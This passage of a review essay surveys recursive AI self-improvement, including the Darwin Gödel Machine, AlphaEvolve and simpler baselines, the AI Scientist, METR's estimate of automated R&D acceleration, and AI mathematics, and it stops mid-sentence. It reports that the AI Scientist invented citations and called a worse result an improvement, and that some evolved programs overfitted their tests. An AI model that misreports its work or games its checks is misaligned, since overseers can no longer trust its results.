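Others think Amodei's plan is far too timid. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models lead to dangerous capabilities, in which case waiting 14 days for each generation would add only 12 weeks. He compares Amodei's approach to slowing a car slightly in thick fog near the Grand Canyon when the driver should stop. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants a pause in AI research and development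 as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than the United States' lead over China.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He also rejects the idea that any particular future for AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable to build.

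That challenges one of Clune's main reasons for his work, that somebody will build self-improving AI anyway, so careful people should take part. His essay gives no argument that self-improving AI is inevitable, although the competitive pressure that the July signatories describe lends the claim some support. Even if it is inevitable, its date may not be fixed, and Amodei is asking for only a year or two.

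Clune's other answer is that people suffer every day, so waiting also harms people. How many people it harms depends on what a slowdown delays and on whether the cures would have reached patients in that time. Comparing those losses with the risk of catastrophe requires a separate calculation.

### Doubts about full autonomy

*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, quotes Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, on AI that designs its own successors. He called full autonomy "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". AI works much faster than people, so the process speeds up as AI does more of it. His institute has also organised a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The ban still leaves room for the benefits later, because it would last only until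 there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably", as quoted in the AI Safety Newsletter.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, was calmer. He said researchers have for years used AI models to help create the next ones, and that past attempts to have models improve AI systems brought minor gains but no big creative leaps. Aguirre thinks companies are now much closer to such leaps. OpenAI says recursive self-improvement could help with safety, but that whether to pursue a rapid version should depend on keeping human control and on "informed democratic choices".

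Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts that the process will deliver what its advocates promise. Recent models have improved most at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics, because developers train them on such tasks. Salvaggio argues that this training doesn't prepare them to choose a research question or recognise a dead end. Similar agents working in a closed loop may also keep repeating themselves.

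Salvaggio's main evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers had AI agents design, run and evaluate studies to answer questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and then graded the work. The agents handled the engineering, but did not use feedback well and kept following approaches that had obviously failed. This is good evidence about the agents tested, but weak evidence about later ones. Salvaggio also reports an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic's models recently improved about twice as fast as before, largely because AI helped with the coding. People still direct much of that research, so the estimate does not show that AI can keep improving AI without them.

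An advocate of open-ended algorithms could agree with Salvaggio about the problem and propose the archive as a solution, since it is meant to prevent this kind of repetition by preserving many different lines of work. But if the foundation model that judges the results scores only a narrow range of work highly, even a large archive may just fill up with more of the same.

### Where the sides part

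Several of the disagreements are about facts:

- Do breakthroughs require a search with no fixed goal? Clune and Stanley think many do, while Bengio and colleagues expect a system that answers questions to speed up science dramatically.
- Can AI keep improving itself without human judgment? Recursive is betting that it can, and Salvaggio doubts it.
- Can safeguards keep up with a system that changes while people study it?
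- How long would it take to make superintelligence safe? Amodei thinks an extra year or two would help greatly, and Lifland thinks many years are necessary.
- Can governments slow the work down, or will somebody do it anyway?

Other disagreements are about values, and more evidence would not settle them:

- How much danger to everyone is acceptable for the sake of people who would die waiting for a cure?
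- Who has to prove their case? Bengio and colleagues apply the precautionary principle, under which developers should not risk a catastrophe whose likelihood nobody knows. Clune goes ahead because he thinks the benefits are more likely to outweigh the risks.
- Who should decide? Clune describes a personal decision, whereas Aguirre's institute would require public support.
- Does it matter whether people make the discoveries? Sheth and colleagues fear that constant invention by machines would leave people with less say over where science and society go, and Weston and Foerster want human researchers to stay involved. An advocate who cares mainly about ending disease may consider that a small price.

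## Does open-ended search find what other methods miss?

The evidence is mixed on whether open-ended searches find things that simpler methods with the same budget would miss. Keeping an archive of odd results seems to help coding agents that rewrite themselves, but much simpler searches often do about as well on mathematical problems.

### Deceptive goals

Researchers call a goal deceptive when the changes that raise the score soonest lead away from the best solution. The maze in which novelty search did well was deceptive. The proposed remedy is to keep stepping stones, which are intermediate solutions that may lead to better ones even if they score poorly.

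An invented example shows when open-ended search helps. Suppose a program needs two changes to become much better. The first makes it slightly worse, and the second helps only after the first. Each edit has a 1 in 100 chance of making either change.

- A search that keeps only the best version has to make both changes in the same edit, which takes 10,000 tries on average.
- A search with an archive makes the first change after about 100 tries and keeps the worse program. If it picks that program as the parent once in every 50 tries, the second change takes about 5,000 more, so the search finishes in roughly half the time.
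- If the archive is so crowded that the search picks that program only once in 200 tries, the second change takes about 20,000 more. Keeping only the best version is then faster.

An archive is therefore useful if good solutions are often reached through worse ones and there is a way to predict which odd results are worth returning to. It may be less useful when a language model that understands the program makes the edits, because the model may propose both changes at once and avoid the worse intermediate version.

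POET provided early evidence for stepping stones. Hughes and colleagues point out that its robots eventually crossed obstacle courses that direct training could not solve. But POET and novelty search both used small simulated robots and random mutations. Current systems use language models to make changes, so researchers have had to retest whether deception matters.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

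The fullest test is the Darwin Gödel Machine. It starts with one simple coding agent, which consists of a foundation model and a scaffold, the surrounding code that gives the model its instructions and tools. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, divide self-improving agents into those that retrain the model and those that change the scaffold. The Darwin Gödel Machine belongs to the second group. Its first agent has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The program then repeats a loop:

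1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes the improvement in a copy of its own code.
4. The program tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and on 50 more if it can still edit code. On one of the two benchmarks, the strongest agents go on to another 140.
5. Any new agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, however low its score.

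The chance of picking an agent as a parent is proportional to

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its working offspring. An agent that solves half the tasks and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.1. One that solves a fifth of them and has no offspring gets about 0.047, so the program still picks it almost half as often.

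Zhang and colleagues ran the loop for 80 iterations each on SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent can fix problems that users reported in real open-source software, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. On SWE-bench, the first agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best later agent solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, the best agent solved 30.7%, up from 14.2% at the start. The same Polyglot agent had scored 38.0% on the smaller set of 50 tasks that the search used. Some drop is normal when a search picks the best of many agents on a short test, because the top score is partly due to luck.

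The improvements were sensible engineering. Later agents could view part of a file instead of all of it and replace one passage without rewriting the rest. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best. People had already thought of these ideas, and OpenHands, an agent that people designed around the same model, solved 51.0% of the same SWE-bench tasks.

Some of the gains carried over to other models. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the scaffold that the SWE-bench run had produced, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% in the original scaffold. The Polyglot scaffold, which the search had developed with o3-mini, transferred poorly. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solved 33.3% of the tasks, compared with 32.0% for the original scaffold.

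To find out which parts of the system mattered, Zhang and colleagues also ran three reduced versions.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No self-improvement: the first agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

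The version without an archive did very badly, but it is a weak baseline. It keeps its latest agent even when that agent is worse than its parent, so one bad change harms every later agent. Even a simple hill-climber would reject the bad change. The version that always modifies the best agent is a fairer test of the stepping-stone argument. The full system beat it by about ten percentage points on SWE-bench and by eight on Polyglot, a difference of four solved tasks (19 against 15).

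The family tree of the winning SWE-bench agent also fits the argument. Two of its ancestors, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A search that always modified the best agent would have passed over both. The dips may not have been necessary, since some other route to an equally good agent might have avoided them.

Few runs and unequal spending also weaken the comparison. Zhang and colleagues report one run of the full system on SWE-bench and three on Polyglot. The Polyglot runs averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but they give no standard deviation for the reduced versions. The SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the versions without self-improvement and without an archive cost about $10,000 each. The full system may have cost more partly because it produced better agents, which go on to longer tests, but nobody knows what the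 reduced versions would have achieved with another $12,000.

The experiment also left much of self-improvement untested. The foundation model's weights stayed frozen. The rules for picking parents and keeping agents were also fixed, so the program improved its agents but not its own search. All the gains were on coding benchmarks, and Zhang and colleagues had to assume that an agent that does better on those is also better at improving itself.

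### Picking parents and sharing discoveries

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption and found that it often fails. An agent's benchmark score correlated only weakly with how well its descendants did. Some high-scoring agents had poor descendants, and some mediocre agents had successful ones. This is good evidence that deception still matters when a language model makes the changes.

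The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by its family's pass rate, which is the number of tests that the agent and its descendants have passed divided by the number they have taken. Suppose agents A and B have two offspring each, and every agent takes 60 tests. A passes 30 and its offspring pass 10 each, so A's family passes 50 tests out of 180, or 28%. B passes 24 and its offspring pass 33 each, so B's family passes 90 out of 180, or 50%. The program would therefore rate B higher, even though A has the better score of its own.

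The program reached a higher score on SWE-bench than earlier self-improving agents in less than half the computing time. It also decides separately when to create an agent and when to test one, and can stop testing an unpromising agent early, which may account for some of the time saved. The selection rule doesn't reward agents for being different and returns to a low-scoring agent only if its descendants do well, so the result supports keeping stepping stones more than it supports diversity for its own sake.

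Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, found that an archive can preserve a variety of good ideas and still waste them. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the branches of the family tree never exchange anything. If one branch develops a better editor and another a better way to debug, no agent has both unless one branch reinvents the other's tool. Weng and colleagues' system picks two parents at a time and lets each learn from the other's code changes and failures. It ranks possible parents by

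score = α × √novelty,

where α is again the share of tasks solved. Novelty measures how much the set of tasks an agent solves differs from the sets that its four most similar neighbours solve.

The group-evolving system scored 71.0% on SWE-bench, against 56.7% for a version built like the Darwin Gödel Machine. On Polyglot the scores were 88.3% and 68.3%. This comparison is fairer than the earlier one because both methods produced about the same number of agents at a similar cost, roughly $13,000 for a SWE-bench run. Weng and colleagues identified nine tool improvements that drove the progress. The best group-evolved agent had eight of them. The best agent from the other version had five, although separate branches had discovered the four it lacked.

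The variety was therefore useful mainly when agents could combine it. But Weng and colleagues changed the selection rule and the sharing at the same time, so their comparison can't show how much the novelty term contributed.

An archive has also produced good results outside these coding benchmarks. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that designs optimisers, programs that look for the lowest point of a mathematical function. On functions held back for testing, its best design averaged 0.967, compared with 0.894 for the best existing optimiser in the comparison. A score of 1 means finding the true lowest point every time. During the search, the score fell from 0.920 to 0.877, recovered to 0.918 and then jumped to 0.971 at step 63. The agent could read the whole history of the search at every step, so it may not have needed to go through the lower-scoring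 designs to come up with the one that scored 0.971.

### AlphaEvolve and its simpler rivals

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is the best-known system that evolves programs with language models. A user supplies a problem description, a starting program and a way to score the results. Language models then repeatedly rewrite the program, drawing on earlier versions that the system picks for quality and variety.

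AlphaEvolve found better methods for multiplying matrices, as *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) recounts. It also improved the known bounds on several mathematical problems. One was the kissing problem, which is to find how many non-overlapping spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 in eleven dimensions.

AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so outside researchers have studied open systems with the same basic design. One of them, *CodeEvolve* (2025), provides evidence that the evolutionary part helps. *CodeEvolve* compared the full method with a simpler form of evolution and with a version that kept giving a model the same starting program. On all the benchmark problems, the full method had better average results than both and needed fewer attempts. One problem is to pack circles into a square so that the sum of their radii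 is as large as possible. With 32 circles, only the full method beat AlphaEvolve's result. Showing the model other programs for inspiration helped more than only refining one line of programs.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They compared ShinkaEvolve, an open system from Sakana AI, with two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method. The first samples many independent programs from a model and keeps the best. The second, sequential sampling, shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, regardless of score. Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems and AlphaEvolve on four. Risi works at Sakana AI and Gideoni did part of the research as an intern there, so the company's interests probably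 don't explain the result.

*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) describes a search method with no archive and no reward for diversity. The method asks a model for many edits to the best program so far and keeps only the best result. In under five hours and about 7,000 attempts, it set a record for packing 26 circles. The researchers also tried adding mechanisms to encourage diversity and combine solutions, and found them all unnecessary.

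| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Sequential sampling | Hill Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.38092 | 0.3810 | 0.3812 | 0.38090 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | not tested |

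The methods in the table used different models and budgets, and some of the margins are tiny. Hill Sampling's record for circles beats the previous one by less than a hundred-millionth. Even so, the results are informative because sequential sampling does not use the scores of earlier programs, while Hill Sampling uses only those scores. If both come close to a system with an elaborate archive, the search rule probably makes little difference on these problems.

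The kissing number is an exception, because AlphaEvolve's result is far ahead of the others. But AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge, so its lead is only weak evidence that the archive helps.

How people set up the problem can matter far more than how the program searches. On the uncertainty inequality, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and the simpler methods all improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to let programs search a larger class of functions, and all the methods they tested reached 0.3482. Hints in the prompt also matter. ShinkaEvolve matched its best published circle packing in all three runs when the prompt was full of expert advice, but in only one of three without that advice.

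In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. A system that can look up new ideas may take over part of that work. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) reports a test on predicting the properties of molecules. Evolution using only the model's own knowledge raised the score from 0.791 to 0.797. When the system also searched the scientific literature, the score reached 0.815.

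Gideoni and colleagues call the current systems a "confined" form of open-endedness, because people choose the problem, its formulation and the test in advance. The results therefore provide little evidence about what a system that also invented its own problems could find, but they weaken the claim that existing successes show the power of open-ended search.

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) analysed 121 runs of four evolutionary systems on mathematical and programming problems. About 30% of the added lines of code were exact copies of lines deleted earlier. The most common type of edit adjusted numerical settings, but rarer edits, such as changes to a program's overall structure, were more likely to raise the score.

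Each run lasted 100 iterations, but the typical winner was only six steps from the starting program in mathematics and four in programming. Most of the effort went into branches that contributed nothing to the winner. An advocate would expect many dead ends, since most biological lineages also die out. But a chain of four to six steps falls far short of the endless accumulation of stepping stones that the theory describes.

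Some of the winners also scored well because they fit the particular test, and could be mistaken for discoveries if they weren't checked elsewhere. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the programming solutions on hidden tests, they found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems.

Archives may help self-modifying agents more because a bad edit can damage an agent's ability to make the next edit, whereas a bad edit to a mathematical program wastes only one cheap attempt. Agents are also expensive to test. Testing a single agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost Zhang and colleagues about $350, enough for 17 of the $20 mathematical searches. With so few attempts available, the choice of which agent to modify next matters much more. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and a well-funded Hill Sampling run on self-modifying agents would be a good way to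 start.

### The predicted plateau

All these systems get most of their ability from a foundation model, so the case for open-ended search also depends on how capable the models can become without it. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues predicted that gains from scaling alone, on passively absorbed data, would "soon plateau" and not lead to superintelligence.

Hughes and colleagues accepted that a dataset could in principle be enough to teach a system to invent, but they doubted that anyone could collect it efficiently in advance. They gave two reasons. The first was that developers might soon run out of high-quality text and images. The second was that a system has to learn to invent by doing it. An inventor tries something, sees what happens and adapts, but written records usually preserve the finished idea and leave out most of the process. They suggested four overlapping ways forward: reinforcement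 learning, self-improvement, generating new tasks, and evolutionary algorithms.

The prediction was wrong if it meant that AI progress would stall, because models have continued to improve quickly since then. OpenHands solved 53.0% of the full SWE-bench with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, and 71.8% with GPT-5 in 2025, though its developers may also have improved the scaffold. General models have also solved famous open problems in mathematics.

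But the prediction concerned only passive data, and developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The model learns from its own attempts, much as Hughes and colleagues recommended. This training suits tasks whose results can be checked, and Salvaggio notes that models have improved most on those tasks.

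Developers' turn to reinforcement learning fits the view that passive data would not be enough, but doesn't prove it. They may have chosen reinforcement learning because it was a cheaper way to improve their models, even though more passive training would also have worked. A proper test would use the same computing power for passive training alone and compare the results.

The success of reinforcement learning is much weaker evidence for open-ended search. In most of this training, people choose the tasks and the program is trained to maximise a fixed score, the approach Stanley and Lehman criticised. The definition used by Hughes and colleagues does cover some reinforcement learning, including AlphaGo, which learned by playing against itself but had the fixed goal of winning at Go. If the definition is that broad, progress through reinforcement learning can't show whether a search also needs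 an archive or a reward for novelty.

The other half of the prediction remains unresolved, because nobody has built a superintelligence by any method. It may also be hard to refute. Hughes and colleagues argue that any superintelligence would be open-ended, because it would keep making discoveries new to people. They could therefore count one as a success for open-endedness even if its developers built it without an open-ended algorithm.

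## Has automated research sped up science and AI development?

Automated research has sped up work in mathematics and in AI itself, two fields where a computer can check many results quickly. There is little evidence that open-ended methods contributed much to this speedup. In the most productive cases, people chose the problems, and often a single prompt to a strong model was enough.

### The AI Scientist

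The AI Scientist is the system closest to what the advocates promised, because it carries out a whole machine-learning study and keeps an archive of ideas. Clune's group built it with Sakana AI and the University of Oxford. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe two versions. The simpler one modifies working code that people supply, and the more open-ended one writes its own code from scratch. Both go through four phases:

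1. **Ideas.** A user names a subfield of machine learning. A language model proposes studies, each with a hypothesis and a plan, and adds them to the archive. It searches the literature and discards ideas that closely resemble published work.
2. **Experiments.** The system writes the code, runs it, draws graphs and takes notes on the results.
3. **Paper.** It turns the notes and graphs into a conference paper, section by section, and searches for works to cite.
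4. **Review.** A separate program, the Automated Reviewer, scores the paper.

In the open-ended version, the experiments form a tree in which each branch is a changed copy of an earlier experiment. The system starts with a rough prototype, tunes its settings, runs the main experiments and then does ablations. To make a new branch, it either tries to repair a program that crashed or tries to improve the experiment that a language model rates most promising. At the end of each stage, it keeps only the best experiment as the starting point for the next. This is closer to hill-climbing with several attempts at each step than to keeping an archive of stepping stones.

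The Automated Reviewer writes five reviews of a paper and combines them into a verdict. Lu and colleagues tested it on past submissions to ICLR, a leading AI conference. On papers from 2025, which its underlying model could not have seen in training, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and its accuracy on rejected papers) was 66%. Human reviewers had the same balanced accuracy in an earlier study at another conference, but they accepted only 17% of the papers that should have been rejected. The Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of such papers, so a good score from it is weak evidence that a paper is good.

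As a better test, the team submitted three of the system's papers to human reviewers at an ICLR workshop in 2025. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. The system did all the writing and coding, but people chose which outputs to take forward. The successful paper came from a pool of 25 ideas, and the team picked it from 24 drafts.

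In that paper, the AI Scientist reported that penalising large changes between a neural network's representations of neighbouring symbols did not help the network handle unfamiliar arithmetic expressions. When the team checked the code, they found that about 57% of the test examples might also have been in the training data, which makes the results less reliable. In another paper, the system described a rise in error from 0.090 to 0.093 as an improvement. It also invented citations, implemented ideas incorrectly, and often came up with very similar ideas in different runs. An archive is meant to prevent such repetition, but it can do so across runs only if each new run starts from the same archive.

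Papers from the simpler version cost about $10 to $15 each. An outside test, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), tried twelve ideas, five of which failed, and produced seven papers for $42 in total. Each paper needed about 3.5 hours of human work, mostly by an undergraduate. The evaluators estimated that the system was 3 to 11 times as fast as a human researcher, but they called the quality relatively low. Weak papers speed up science only if finding the good ideas in them takes less effort than coming up with those ideas independently.

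These tests used models that are now old. The Automated Reviewer gave higher scores to papers from newer models and to papers based on more experiments. Today's models would probably do better, although in an experiment that Salvaggio reports, agents in 2026 still handled the engineering much better than the research decisions. Neither of the improvements that Lu and colleagues measured shows whether the archive helps, which would require comparing the system with one that generates each idea from scratch on the same budget.

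### Faster progress at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI speeds up AI development comes from inside Anthropic, an AI company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where success is clearly defined.

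According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the assessment. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

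The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The result also depends on choices that the confidence interval does not cover. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR settled on a factor of about two, but said 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

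METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. On a simple reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR is much less sure of the 80% figure, and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025.

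Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was still free to publish its main conclusions, and said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

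Anthropic's own figures were similar, although it described them more cautiously. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company told the public in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and said that the true figure might plausibly be above it. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

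This is encouraging evidence for Zhang and colleagues' promise of earlier benefits, because AI seems to be helping better AI arrive sooner. It is much weaker evidence for their method, because the 80% figure covers all kinds of AI help, including ordinary coding assistants.

### Mathematics by prompt and by team

Mathematics has produced the clearest results, partly because a computer can check a proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about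 9% of them.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an earlier and smaller release, describes ten results from August 2026 in fields ranging from geometry to cryptography. Finding the solutions cost only about $2,000 in computing at the company's prices for an existing model. People then worked with the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model wrote versions that a computer could check.

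eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* adds a useful comparison. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said that the public model Claude Fable reproduced about half of the ten results within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access. Since the model could not look up OpenAI's proofs, this suggests that many of the solutions were within reach of any sufficiently strong model. OpenAI's result on the unit distance problem, an old question about points in a plane, came from a general-purpose model too. It was not a system built to search through proof strategies, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

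Google DeepMind used a much more elaborate method for the number theory it posted in December 2026. The subject is number systems in which factorisation goes wrong. An ordinary whole number splits into primes in only one way, but if √−5 is added to the whole numbers, 6 can be written both as 2 × 3 and as (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). Mathematicians measure this failure with the class group, a finite set of objects that can be added together. Some of these objects, x, give zero when five copies are added:

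5x = 0.

In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that the number of such objects averages exactly 2 across the imaginary quadratic fields, the systems made with square roots of negative numbers. Mathematicians had proved the matching statement for three copies in 1971, but for five they had not even shown that the average stays finite. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), DeepMind's first paper presents a proof of the case of five. The second returns to the case of three, and its main result implies that the size of the class group is divisible by three for a positive proportion of quadratic fields. DeepMind says it checked the main theorems of both papers by computer and will release the code for the check soon.

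The proofs came from Cogentic, a team of AI agents that run on an internal version of Gemini 4. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) describes how it works. A coordinating agent splits the problem into several lines of attack, and independent agents work on each. Some reviewers then look for errors in each draft, while others compare drafts to find shared mistakes. The reviewers treat every step as wrong until somebody proves it. If they reject a draft but one of its intermediate results holds up, they recheck that result and store it for later rounds in a permanent ledger, which also lists dead ends.

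The agents reached the answer in stages. First they greatly improved a bound that had stood for 26 years, and then they proved that the average is finite. The researchers encouraged them to go for the exact value, and they eventually reached 2. An important step was to introduce a second object, y, and replace the condition on five copies with two simpler ones:

2x = y and 2y = −x.

Substituting the first into the second gives 4x = −x, or 5x = 0. In this form, the problem resembled the case of three, but the agents still had to use tools from a distant field to finish the proof.

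Carlo Pagano, a number theorist at DeepMind and Concordia University in Montreal, guided the work. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture*, notes that Lenstra had supervised Pagano's doctorate. Pagano's guidance may have helped the agents avoid poor directions, so the result does not show what they could have done alone. But according to 杨 (2026), in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*, Google had posted six Cogentic papers a week earlier for which the agents started from the problem statement and worked without a mathematician.

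The OpenAI manuscripts suggest that a strong model can solve many open problems without an elaborate search. The DeepMind proof suggests that a team of agents with a good memory may be worth using on a particularly hard problem. The two cases are hard to compare directly because the models, problems, budgets and human help all differed. OpenAI could also try thousands of problems and publish the successes, whereas Pagano and the agents needed to solve a particular one.

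A model given a single prompt may also search through many approaches before it answers. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that most of one successful OpenAI prompt was meant to make the model put in enough effort. He expects more supposedly hard problems to have easy solutions, because a reputation for difficulty discourages people from working on them. If he is right, some of the successes came from persistence on neglected problems and didn't require a new way of searching.

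Other results favour teams of agents. Tandemly's *The model scored 19%. The system scored 48%* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 19% of very hard mathematics problems alone and 48% of them inside a DeepMind system with parallel agents, stored failures and compulsory reviews. Google (2026) says that teams using Gemini 3.7 Flash solved seven open problems. But a team makes many attempts and checks them, so it normally uses much more computing power than a single attempt. A fairer test would let the lone model make repeated attempts with the same amount of computing power. Aarhus University describes the strongest mathematical systems as typically agents built around general models, which fits the view that both the model and the surrounding system matter.

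People supplied the problems at both companies, so neither company's work was open-ended in the sense Stanley and Lehman intended. Cogentic's ledger resembles an archive in that a useful step can survive the failure of the draft it came from. But the reviewers keep only results they can prove, and do not reward an approach for being unusual. The ledger is better evidence for the value of stepping stones than for searching without a goal, and it is unknown how much either the ledger or AlphaEvolve's archive contributed.

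Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, warned after the August results that mathematics is a special case. It offers right-or-wrong feedback and endless practice problems, which cancer research lacks. The same caution applies to METR's estimate, which covers well-specified tasks.

### A disputed enzyme

Biology provides a less certain example. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours, or roughly 20,000 hours of combined work, and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. As of early October, nobody yet knew what the new system does.

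Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was essentially the same as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mestre did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said in The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them.

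Whoever is right about the guidance, the Copenhagen work reduces how much the agents can be credited with adding. If the two findings are the same, people had already made the discovery, and the agents' search only made it public sooner. The search may still have been much faster than the human work, which would matter for enzymes that nobody has found yet. But the agents' speed is little evidence about open-ended methods, because searching a large database in parallel is useful whether or not the search keeps odd results and builds on them.

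### Finding, understanding and use

Automated search can speed up finding results without speeding up the rest of science as much. Biologists, for example, still have to learn the enzyme's function before they can decide whether it is useful. In the number theory case, Pagano understood the main idea only after the agents had completed the proof. Understanding it took extra time but led to more discoveries. He extended the idea from five to every odd prime and gave the general method back to the agents, which used it to produce a new proof of the 1971 theorem and the results in the second paper.

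Computer checking helps with only part of this, because it can show that a proof is correct but not why it works or whether the result matters. About 45% of OpenAI's 722 October papers came with code for such a check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Mathematicians must check the remaining 400 or so in other ways. If one expert needed a week to understand each paper, all 722 would take about 14 years.

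A result can also be correct, well understood and of no practical use. One of Cogentic's November papers gives a method for splitting large numbers into their prime factors, and proves a limit on its running time that had previously rested on unproven assumptions. This was a theoretical advance, but 杨 explains that the formula for the running time contains a constant of 105, compared with about 1.92 for the method engineers already use. The new method therefore doesn't factor numbers any faster on a real computer.

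The gap between faster steps and faster science can be calculated. Suppose a research project takes 20 weeks: 10 to write code, 6 to run experiments and 4 to interpret the results and decide what to do next. AI then speeds up the coding and nothing else. If p is the share of the original time spent on coding, and coding becomes s times as fast, then

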